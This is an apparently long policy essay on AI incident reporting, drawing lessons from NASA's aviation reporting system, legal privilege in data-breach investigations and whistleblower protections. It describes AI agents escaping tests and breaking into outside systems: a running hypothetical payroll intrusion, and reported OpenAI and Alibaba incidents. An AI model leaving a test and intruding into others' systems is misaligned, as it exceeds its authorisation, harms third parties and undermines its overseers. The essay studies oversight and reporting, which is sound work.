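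For the pilot, this works like free insurance. In the model of reporting costs, filing doesn't change the chance of discovery but removes most of the penalty. The pilots' association AOPA confirms in *NASA ASRS reports* that pilots often file to get the waiver.

Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*, mentions captains who wrote that they were reporting for themselves and the first officer, but the protection covers only the person named on the report's identification strip. NASA prefers separate reports anyway, because several accounts of an event give a fuller picture.

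The system's confidentiality also does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA asks people not to send it reports of either. If they do, NASA forwards the reports with the names still on them. Accident reports go to the FAA and to the NTSB, the separate agency that investigates accidents. Crime reports go to the Department of Justice and the FAA.

### What the reports cannot measure

The number of reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). This was probably because more pilots knew about the system and the waiver, since flying had surely not become ten times more dangerous. NASA (1996) counted 2,568 reports for March of that year, including 2,452 from pilots and 83 from controllers. Controllers see many of the same events, so these figures are a better measure of who files reports than of who notices hazards.

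Reports to NASA can show that a hazard exists and how it comes about, but not how common it is. If reports of misheard instructions at one airport double, there may have been twice as many mistakes, or a poster in the crew room may have prompted more pilots to report them. Pilots also have more reason to report a violation than a hazard that breaks no rule. And according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the agency does not verify the reports.

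To calculate a rate, someone has to count every event of a given kind and compare the total with the amount of flying. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that customers trust aviation because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. A voluntary exchange for AI incidents could not produce such a rate, however many companies joined.

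The European Union has tried to get more complete reporting without giving up leniency. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff to report certain kinds of occurrence within 72 hours, and lets them report anything else voluntarily. Authorities must keep personal details out of the database. Subject to national criminal law, governments must also refrain from proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know about only through a report, but wilful misconduct is not protected. The American waiver is broader in one respect, because it also helps pilots whose violations the regulator discovered by other means. However, reporting to NASA is voluntary, so a pilot who doesn't report breaks no law and only loses the waiver's protection.

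### The draft for AI

The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, the alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

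Members would send their reports to the exchange itself. They would have to report an AI system that gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios. The exchange would look for failures that recur across companies and, where appropriate, publish tests, detection rules, sample configurations and advice on responding to incidents.

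The Linux Foundation, which hosts the proposal, promises independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings, but *flight recorders without immunity*, by the AI company TinyFish, lists a governance structure among the things SAFE still lacks. According to the terms quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the members' own public reports would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints".

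In September, the alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. On 9 October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that the Linux Foundation was now running the alliance and had hundreds more companies to vet. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members.

SAFE's supporters present it as a version of ASRS, but some describe ASRS wrongly. The Linux Foundation calls ASRS a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents, although NASA passes accident reports on to other agencies. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder. Flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, whereas NASA's analysts work from written reports and phone conversations.

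This confusion matters because SAFE would offer ASRS's confidentiality for events that aviation treats as accidents. Under NASA's rules, staff would forward the payroll report to investigators with the developer's name on it. They would keep the report confidential only if someone had stopped the agent before it did any damage. The success of ASRS therefore doesn't support sharing the details of a serious AI incident confidentially, though there may be good reasons to do so.

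### A public body in the middle

Accascina likes the idea of SAFE but thinks it lacks an equivalent of NASA, a public institution with no power to punish and no commercial interest in the result. Whoever runs the exchange will define what counts as an incident and which evidence matters. He expects companies close to the leading AI markets, without bad intent, to do so from their own point of view. He compares this with the management of internet names and addresses. The US government began moving it towards private coordination in 1998, and in his view the arrangement gained international legitimacy only in 2016.

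Industry influence can help a reporting system. FAA's *NASA Reporting* describes the involvement of the whole aviation community, through an advisory committee, as a major factor in ASRS's success. But the committee only advises NASA, which receives the reports and publishes the findings.

Accascina also demands that reports stay confidential and the lessons be made public, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. In the payroll case, the developer could ask the exchange to withhold how the agent got out of the test. Someone else would decide, and would have to reconsider once the developer had fixed the filter. This is clearly better than letting each member publish "when appropriate".

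His remedy for the missing institution is weaker than his criticism. He wants bodies such as the OECD, which already runs a monitor of AI incidents, to help define the categories and spread the lessons, but he says they need no access to confidential reports. NASA's staff read every report, so they can check whether a published lesson matches what pilots told them. The OECD couldn't check this and would have to trust the exchange.

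Some earlier proposals were closer to ASRS. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) asked the US Congress to set up a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues collected other proposals, including a 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues that called for a neutral third party to gather incidents under non-disclosure agreements and remove the names. In 2023, Shrishak proposed a near-miss system that follows almost every ASRS rule, with limited immunity from fines and a proof of submission sent to the reporter before the identifying details are deleted. Shrishak also warned that a private database lacks a regulator to give companies a reason to report their own near misses.

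SAFE has this problem because a private exchange has no penalties to waive. TinyFish adds that the draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact, so a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the logs a member preserved for the exchange. The FAA's waiver doesn't stop private lawsuits either, but a pilot is less exposed to them, mainly because NASA keeps so little information about him.

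The alliance is relying on the habits of the cybersecurity industry, where companies already exchange information about threats. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. But a company that warns others about a hacker is usually reporting someone else's wrongdoing, while a developer whose agent broke into a payroll firm would be reporting its own failure. Mark Weatherford, also of Nvidia, conceded to Tech.eu that somebody will always ask whether sharing is best for their company.

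### Radar

In a comment posted on 18 August under Accascina's essay, a reader named Justin Philip Flores objected that aviation authorities don't depend on pilots to find out what happened. Controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything. He wrote that the public knew nothing about the recent AI incidents until the developers chose to speak.

Radar also helps make the waiver valuable. If nobody could have seen Accascina enter the airspace, he would have had no penalty to avoid and less reason to file a report. Immunity would likewise be worth little to AI developers if nobody inspected them. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists, which is true but doesn't answer the objection.

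Flores's own examples suggest that AI incidents can sometimes be detected independently, as radar allows in aviation. A cloud firewall caught an experimental Alibaba agent, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. But outsiders see very little. Alibaba's team first mistook the alarm for an ordinary security incident, and traced it to their own agent only by comparing the firewall's timestamps with the agent's training records. A payroll firm that notices odd traffic has no such records. If an agent never leaves the developer's network, only the developer has evidence of the incident.

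SAFE might improve on this. Its members include Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, which watch for attacks on many customers. If several members reported the same strange traffic in one week, the exchange could warn the others and ask developers whether any had been running a test. But it could not make them answer, and it would have even less influence over developers that hadn't joined.

### A pilot and a corporation

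If a government offered AI developers the FAA's waiver word for word, a frontier developer that runs tests every day might lose it after its first recorded violation and rarely qualify again. The waiver's limit on past violations assumes that a careful pilot can go five years without one. It would also be hard to decide what was inadvertent. Accascina misheard a radio call, whereas in the payroll case an engineer forgot to switch on a filter, a manager may have thought a second filter too expensive, and the agent left the test although nobody had told it to.

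The ten-day limit would transfer much better, and it would give developers some reason to read their logs. The clock can start when the reporter should have known about the event, so a developer that left its logs unread for a year could not then claim to have reported promptly.

But immunity could weaken a company's motive to prevent mistakes more than it weakens a pilot's. A pilot is in the aircraft, so he has a strong reason to avoid the next mistake even if the FAA doesn't punish him, and his waiver doesn't protect his airline. A payroll leak doesn't physically endanger a developer's managers, so a full waiver could remove their main reason to pay for the second filter.

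A more faithful copy of ASRS would protect engineers and contractors instead of the company. Each could file a separate report, as a captain and a first officer do, and the exchange could compare several accounts with the one the company's lawyers had approved. But an engineer has more to fear from her employer than from a regulator, and waiving government penalties would not save her job.

Removing names also works less well for AI. A pilot's story about a misheard instruction still makes sense without the name of the pilot or the airline, but an agent's records are harder to redact. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's memory, its use of tools and its messages to other agents. Any of these could contain personal data or company secrets,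 and the experts warned that reports might leak and that attackers might target the reporting system.

The other difficulty is that there are so few frontier developers that a report could reveal its source even without a name. Pilots filed 2,452 reports in one month, so a misheard instruction could have come from any of many crews. A break-in during a security test might fit only a handful of developers. SAFE may be better able to hide the identities of companies that only use agents. Visa, Capital One and BlackRock are members of the alliance, and a report from "a financial company" could come from thousands of firms.

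For the frontier developers, the exchange could wait until it had several similar cases and publish them together, so that no single company stood out. But waiting is also dangerous, since TWA 514 crashed only six weeks after the first crew's near miss.

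## Data breaches: investigations arranged so that no report can be used in court

SAFE cites the cybersecurity practice of companies warning one another about threats. Companies are less open after a breach of their own systems. In the United States, a breached company often calls a lawyer first, who hires the investigators and may tell them not to write a report.

### One report, commissioned in two ways

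Suppose the developer in the payroll case hires a forensic firm to reconstruct what happened on its computer system. Three weeks later, the firm delivers a 40-page report explaining that an engineer switched off the filter and that nobody watched the logs over the weekend. The report also recommends a second filter. The payroll firm then sues and asks for the report.

A developer will probably have to hand over a report that its head of engineering commissioned to repair the system, but it may be able to withhold an identical report that a law firm commissioned to advise it about the lawsuit. US law offers two protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to give or obtain legal advice, including those with experts whom the lawyer needs. Work-product immunity covers material that lawyers and their experts prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. A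 court can override work-product immunity if the other side has a substantial need for the material and can't get an equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship.

Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so the payroll firm can demand the logs. But it will have to pay its own experts to interpret them, and it won't find out what the developer's experts thought had gone wrong.

Most companies investigate a breach both to repair their systems and to prepare for the lawsuits they expect. According to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), judges decide which purpose was primary by looking at who hired the forensic firm and when, who supervised and paid it, and who read the results. Advice on improving security counts against the company, because it would want such advice even if nobody sued.

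### Capital One

In 2019, a hacker stole personal data on 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The day after it discovered the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Together they hired Mandiant, a forensic firm, to work at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report set out a timeline, the controls that had failed and the repairs the bank should make. Mandiant sent it first to the lawyers, who shared it with the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff.

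Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them the report because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been different without the prospect of a lawsuit. The court noted that managers and technicians had received the report, and that the bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach. But both are signs of good preparation, since a forensic firm on retainer can start sooner and technicians need to know what failed to fix it.

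The retailer Target had done better in court after a breach in 2013. The payment-card industry's rules required an investigation whose results Target had to share, so it ran a second one under its lawyers' supervision. In 2015 a court let Target withhold the second investigation from the plaintiffs. But nobody in Schwarcz and colleagues' study recommended running two investigations to gain this protection, and the lawyers in the study considered it too expensive.

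After the Capital One ruling, many lawyers no longer trusted privilege to protect a report, so the safest solution was to have no report at all. One lawyer explained that if a plaintiff asks for a report, it is much easier to say, "I'm sorry, we don't have one."

### What the lawyers and investigators said

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. All 23 lawyers said they didn't always encourage a written final report. About half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer had received written reports in about 75% of cases before Capital One, and now went without one in at least 75%. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked his firm for a formal report in less than 5% of cases.

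When investigators do write a report, lawyers usually help draft it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable.

Several lawyers were especially worried about recommendations. If the investigators suggest nine improvements and the company makes three, a plaintiff can use the other six against it after the next breach. Many lawyers therefore preferred to pass on the advice orally. One investigator pointed out that he can't read 7,000 internet addresses over the phone, and that the person who takes the call may soon leave the company. IT staff also lose a document they could have shown managers when asking for money.

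Trying to secure privilege can also slow the investigation. Some lawyers prefer a forensic firm that has never worked for the client, because a judge is more likely to believe that it was hired to help the lawyers. The new firm then has to learn the network while the intruder may still be inside. Employees who know the systems best may have to leave a call as soon as they have answered the lawyers' questions.

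Several lawyers said they were more likely to commission a report when the company had defended itself well and less likely when its security was very poor. The worst failures will therefore tend to be missing from the written record.

Outsiders get even less information. Insurers almost never see anything the investigators write, and a broker said that lawyers showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them take screenshots. What regulators get depends on how much the company has to fear from them. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission because his clients had to deal with it on other matters. Many thought it wasn't worth complying with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because they considered it either too understaffed to act or likely to punish a company whether or not it cooperated. A state insurance regulator usually got what it wanted because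 it could threaten to revoke an insurer's licence.

Interviews like these can show that a practice exists and how people explain it, but as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge, they can't establish how common it is or prove what caused it. Lawyers looking back on their work before 2020 may exaggerate the change, and the study didn't measure whether companies without reports suffer more breaches later. Investigators also have a commercial interest in writing reports. But the lawyers described the practice themselves, and the sample included lawyers from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, so the practice seems well established in that part of the market.

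### Does candour need privilege?

The lawyers argue that people investigate more honestly when they don't expect an opponent to read their first guesses. In one case, hackers had compromised the IT director's computer, and the chief executive immediately concluded that they had got in through it. Timestamps later showed that the breach had begun earlier. In another case, a preliminary report accused the company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance". A plaintiff could use either statement against the company, even if the investigators later withdrew it.

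The aftermath of Capital One supports this argument. When the court removed the protection from one report, lawyers responded by commissioning fewer. As a result, future plaintiffs gained little from the ruling and companies lost a record of what had gone wrong.

But companies do a lot of candid work without privilege. Privilege rarely covers security audits done before a breach. After hackers broke into the health insurer Premera Blue Cross, a court refused to let the company withhold its audits from 2013 and 2014. Most of the people interviewed still thought companies would keep commissioning audits, because preventing a breach matters more than avoiding the legal risk. But some lawyers tone the audits down, and one told a team to leave an alarming assessment as a draft.

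The legal risk after a breach may also be smaller than companies think. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and few lawsuits get far enough for a court to order the company to produce documents. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that law firms specialising in breaches overstate this risk partly to keep control of the work.

For an AI developer, routine safety testing resembles the audits, and the inquiry into the payroll incident resembles the investigation after a breach. The developer has good reason to keep testing without privilege, but it is much less likely to write a frank account of the payroll incident, because it can already see who might sue.

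### Uber's bug bounty

Withholding an expert's analysis can be lawful even when it is unhelpful. Uber's security chief went further and concealed the breach itself.

In 2016 two hackers broke into Uber's Amazon storage and stole the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The FTC was already investigating how Uber protected its data. Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, treated the break-in as a bug-bounty matter. Uber paid the hackers through its bug-bounty program and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. The public learned of the breach in November 2017, after Uber changed chief executives.

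A bug-bounty program pays outside researchers who find a security hole and report it without abusing it. Secrecy makes sense until the company has repaired the hole, and if the researcher has taken nothing, there may be no victims to warn. The hackers Uber paid had already taken data on 57 million customers. The bounty and the agreements made the theft look like a bug report on paper, but that label made no difference to the customers.

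A jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction of justice and misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime he knew about. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. He appealed, arguing that the trial judge should have given the jury two instructions he had proposed, but the federal appeals court in California upheld the conviction in March 2025. Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025) summarised the ruling as finding that the bug-bounty label and the non-disclosure agreements did not remove any illegality. The court amended its opinion that November, in McKeown's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), but left the conviction in place and refused a rehearing by a larger panel.

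A prosecution like Sullivan's still depends on someone revealing the breach, which may be easier for new managers who had no part in the decision to hide it.

An AI developer could use a similar label. In the payroll case, it could call the agent's intrusion an unplanned security test, pay the payroll firm a consulting fee and ask it to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The 3,000 people in the records would not be told about the intrusion. A reporting law can make this harder if it defines an incident by what the agent did and took, whatever the companies later call it.

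### Two federal laws

Congress has tried to make sharing less risky. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts information that companies share from public-records requests, limits their liability for sharing it and preserves any legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. To get most of its protections, a company that shares with the government has to remove personal information first and use a particular Department of Homeland Security process.

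Schwarcz and colleagues point out that someone suing over the breach itself may still obtain the same information. The Act also does not cover investigations that leave no written findings. It is also unclear whether an AI developer's account of its own agent's behaviour would count as a threat indicator.

The Act also lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address concerns about free speech. Industry groups warn that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity. As of 2 November, a temporary measure kept the Act in force only until 11 December. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber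 threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the Act's liability protections to last through 2035. Until Congress agrees, a company setting up a sharing program can't be sure that the protections will last through the winter.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain companies in sectors such as finance, energy, healthcare and information technology to report cyber incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, including which weaknesses the attackers used and what defences were in place. Reporting doesn't waive privilege, and the report itself doesn't create liability. The law leaves the government's cybersecurity agency to define a reportable incident through regulation.

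This law is mainly about attacks on the reporting company's own systems. In the payroll case, the duty would more naturally fall on the payroll firm, if the law covered it, and that firm hadn't noticed anything.

### Protecting the analysis and releasing the evidence

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would arise from the breach itself, whether lawyers or engineers ran the investigation. It would cover discussions among the company's technical staff, and the company wouldn't lose it by showing the report to an insurer, regulator or business partner. They also suggest adapting the rule of evidence that stops plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of earlier negligence.

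In exchange, companies would have to disclose more of the raw evidence. A modest version of this proposal would extend the 2022 law's reporting duty to all severe incidents. A more ambitious version would create a separate process for collecting server logs, copies of disks and other files, which plaintiffs could then obtain. In the payroll case, the 40-page report would stay private, and the payroll firm would get a reliable copy of the logs. The contractor could write down what she thought had happened without creating a document that the other side's lawyers could use.

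A legislature would have to adopt both parts. The privilege alone would give companies more secrecy and plaintiffs nothing in return, a danger that Schwarcz and colleagues recognise.

The exchange suits AI quite well, because agents already produce detailed logs that are easy to copy. The difficulty is deciding when the privilege begins. A frontier developer's tests often turn up strange behaviour, and if each case counted as an incident, the developer could bring much of its ordinary safety research under the privilege. For a similar reason, Schwarcz and colleagues reject earlier proposals to cover work done before a breach. One solution would be to grant the privilege only for incidents that the developer has reported to a regulator, which would also give developers another reason to report.

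### The same problem for AI insurers

Insurers are already asking for better records of AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include insurers, academics and employees of AI companies, recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. It also recommends that the industry build a shared database of incidents.

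Most of the risk from AI agents, they write, currently falls under cyber and liability policies that weren't priced for it. AI incidents are therefore likely to be handled the way data breaches are. An investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that many of the emergency numbers on cyber policies go straight to a law firm. A company whose AI agent has just damaged a customer's system may call the same number and get the same instructions about what to put in writing.

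Insurers may also find it hard to insist on reports. In the earlier interviews, they worried that customers would switch to other insurers, and they knew they might have to pay if a plaintiff used the report to win. One insurer had drafted a clause requiring policyholders to hand over all reports, but wasn't yet pressing customers to accept it. If all insurers made the same demand, as Trout and colleagues would like for AI, customers couldn't avoid it by switching, but insurers would still have to pay for lawsuits that the reports helped plaintiffs win.

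In voluntary practices published in October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies ask developers for many of the documents that breach lawyers try to avoid, including root-cause analyses and after-action reports. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) warns that a candid report could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Some AI developers have published accounts of their incidents despite this risk. But a published account may differ from what the engineers first wrote, and usually only people inside the company can compare the two.

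## Employees who report on their own company

An engineer who knows that her company's published account is incomplete may have signed a contract that forbids her to say so. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such contracts until 2024, when some of them objected publicly. The dispute still influences how laws and companies treat whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger in their own organisation.

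### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked losing this equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

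A non-disparagement agreement is broader than a promise to keep secrets, because it can forbid criticism that uses only public facts. It also makes silence hard to interpret, because former employees who say nothing about a company's safety practices may have no complaints or may be afraid of losing their equity.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*, they asked AI companies to

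- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up a verifiable, anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent organisations;
- let employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets; and
- not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was needed and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But the hotline, which had opened in April, was for reporting concerns to the company, and the letter had also asked for a way to report them to outsiders.

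A month later, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the complaint said that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators, and required them to give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. In October, OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which told staff how to report misconduct. The company now says explicitly that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC and the California Attorney General.

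### Three people on shift

Better contracts don't stop a manager from guessing who reported an incident. Suppose a regulator receives the log from the payroll incident with an unsigned letter. Forty people can read the developer's internal channel about the incident, but only 12 of them work on the team that ran the test, and only three of those were on shift on Monday morning when somebody copied the log.

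If the regulator asks the company only about an agent that reached a payroll server, any of the 40 employees could be the source, and a manager who guesses at random has a 2.5% chance of being right. If the regulator mentions the switched-off filter, which only the team knew about, the chance rises to about 8%. If it shows the company the log, whose last entry reveals when somebody copied it, the chance rises to about 33%.

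The manager will probably also have reason to suspect one person more than the others. Suppose the contractor had already complained to him about the filter, so he thinks she is eight times as likely to be the source as either of the other two. He will then be 80% sure it was her. This situation is common, because most people try their own organisation first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC had first tried to raise the problem internally, so their managers already knew who was unhappy by the time they wrote to the regulator.

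The regulator can make the source harder to find, but each step makes the report harder for others to check or use:

| What the regulator does before sharing the report | Possible sources | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the name | 3 | Little, since others can still check the log |
| Also removes the log and its times | 12 | Proof that nobody noticed for 36 hours |
| Also calls the filter "a safeguard" | 40 | The detail that other developers need to look for the same fault |
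| Also waits until the company has told all 2,000 employees | 2,000 | Weeks in which the company might delete logs and others might repeat the mistake |

A regulator with inspection powers can do better by asking the developer for the logs of every test that quarter, as if for a routine inspection, and finding the payroll incident there. It then has evidence it can show to anyone, and the request doesn't single out Monday morning. This takes longer, and it works only if the regulator also makes such requests when it has no tip.

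If the manager wrongly blames one of the other two people on shift, that colleague may lose her job, and the real source has to decide whether to come forward.

Meta may recently have identified sources who had tried to stay anonymous. Six people gave information to a Senate subcommittee for a September 2025 hearing on Meta's research into child safety, and only two testified in public. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that the office received a letter in July 2026 alleging that Meta had recently fired two of the anonymous sources after they cooperated with the Senate. Grassley asked Meta whether it disagreed. The allegation doesn't establish that Meta knew they were sources or fired them for cooperating.

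### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what happened to whistleblowers in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. For each case, they spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and news reports and filled in 58 fields, including the whistleblower's motives and what the employer did next.

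Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure includes only the 17 clear cases, and the higher one also includes those where the evidence was inconclusive. Harassment and unjust dismissal were the most common forms, and four people received death threats. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of cases, and at least 40% of the whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on what they reported.

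Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 87% had a moral motive and 27% were motivated at least partly by money. But only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so the 27% figure doesn't show how people would respond if rewards were widely available. Four of the 30 sought and got anonymity, but two of them later lost it.

We can't infer from this sample how often whistleblowers in general suffer retaliation. Some of these cases may be famous because of the retaliation, and sources who were never identified are unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Both problems would make the figure too high. However, the lists also leave out people whose employers frightened them into silence early on. Even if the 30 were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, 17 out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

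The sample is even less informative about what would persuade more people to speak, because everyone in it did. Fear troubled 43% of them and probably a larger share of those who stayed silent, but nobody knows how many people stayed silent. Beri and Baker acknowledge most of these limits, and think the low figure for anonymity comes partly from choosing famous cases. They still recommend anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and financial rewards. They base the recommendation for rewards partly on a review of experiments in which payment made people more likely to report.

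Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does with 10% to 30%. This would work badly when penalties are small. The largest fine under California's law on frontier AI is $1 million, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000. If the contractor had Kokotajlo's equity and a one-in-three chance of losing it, her expected loss would be about $670,000. They do say that penalties have to be high, and that AI whistleblowers may need more than 30%.

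### What the law protects

The California Legislature's *SB 53* bars frontier developers from using contracts or other means to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, and from retaliating against those who do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report a violation of SB 53 itself, but only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee.

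Under California's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Copying 3,000 payroll records falls far below that threshold. An employee could argue that the same agent might do far worse next time, but she would need reasonable cause to believe it.

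The contractor who found the payroll incident probably couldn't rely on SB 53. California Assembly analysts say the bill was changed to remove contractors from its whistleblower protections. An employee could report the same log with more protection.

An employee who does qualify may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. California also requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that an officer or director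 accused in the report doesn't get that summary.

To send the monthly updates, the company needs a channel that lets it write back to somebody it can't identify, such as a numbered mailbox. The quarterly summaries are probably more important, because they make it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint. But a director may hear about an urgent danger three months late unless somebody tells the board sooner.

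The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and they can report to an authority without first telling the company. An employer that punishes someone who has reported must prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects some people who go to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

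The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Sources can stay anonymous and still answer the office's follow-up questions, which removes one of the main drawbacks of anonymous reporting. But the EU's Whistleblower Directive did not protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act until eight months after the tool opened.

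The directive covers breaches of law, so someone reporting a danger has to connect it to a legal duty. This may be easier in Europe than in most American states, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The protection also works through member states' national laws, so an engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but she probably can't use European law to get her job back if she is fired for it.

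The United States has no general law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal protections mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill part of this gap. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, so the contractor in the payroll case would qualify. It would protect them when they report violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

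Sayidali and colleagues describe this last category as protecting anyone who discloses such a danger. The text is slightly narrower, because it protects reports that a company failed to respond properly to the danger. If the contractor writes to a regulator ten minutes after reading the logs, her company hasn't yet had a chance to respond badly. To be protected, she would have to argue that the agent's intrusion broke federal law, or that leaving the filter off was already a failure to respond to a known danger. Congress could fix this by also protecting reports of the danger itself.

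The bill would protect a source who goes to a regulator, the police, Congress or someone with authority inside the company, but not one who goes to the press. If the employer retaliated, the source could complain to the Department of Labor, and take the case to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and twice the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights, not even one that sends disputes to private arbitration.

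The bill's rules of proof come from the law that protects airline workers. An employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These rules matter when the two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissal. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections were unrelated to the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

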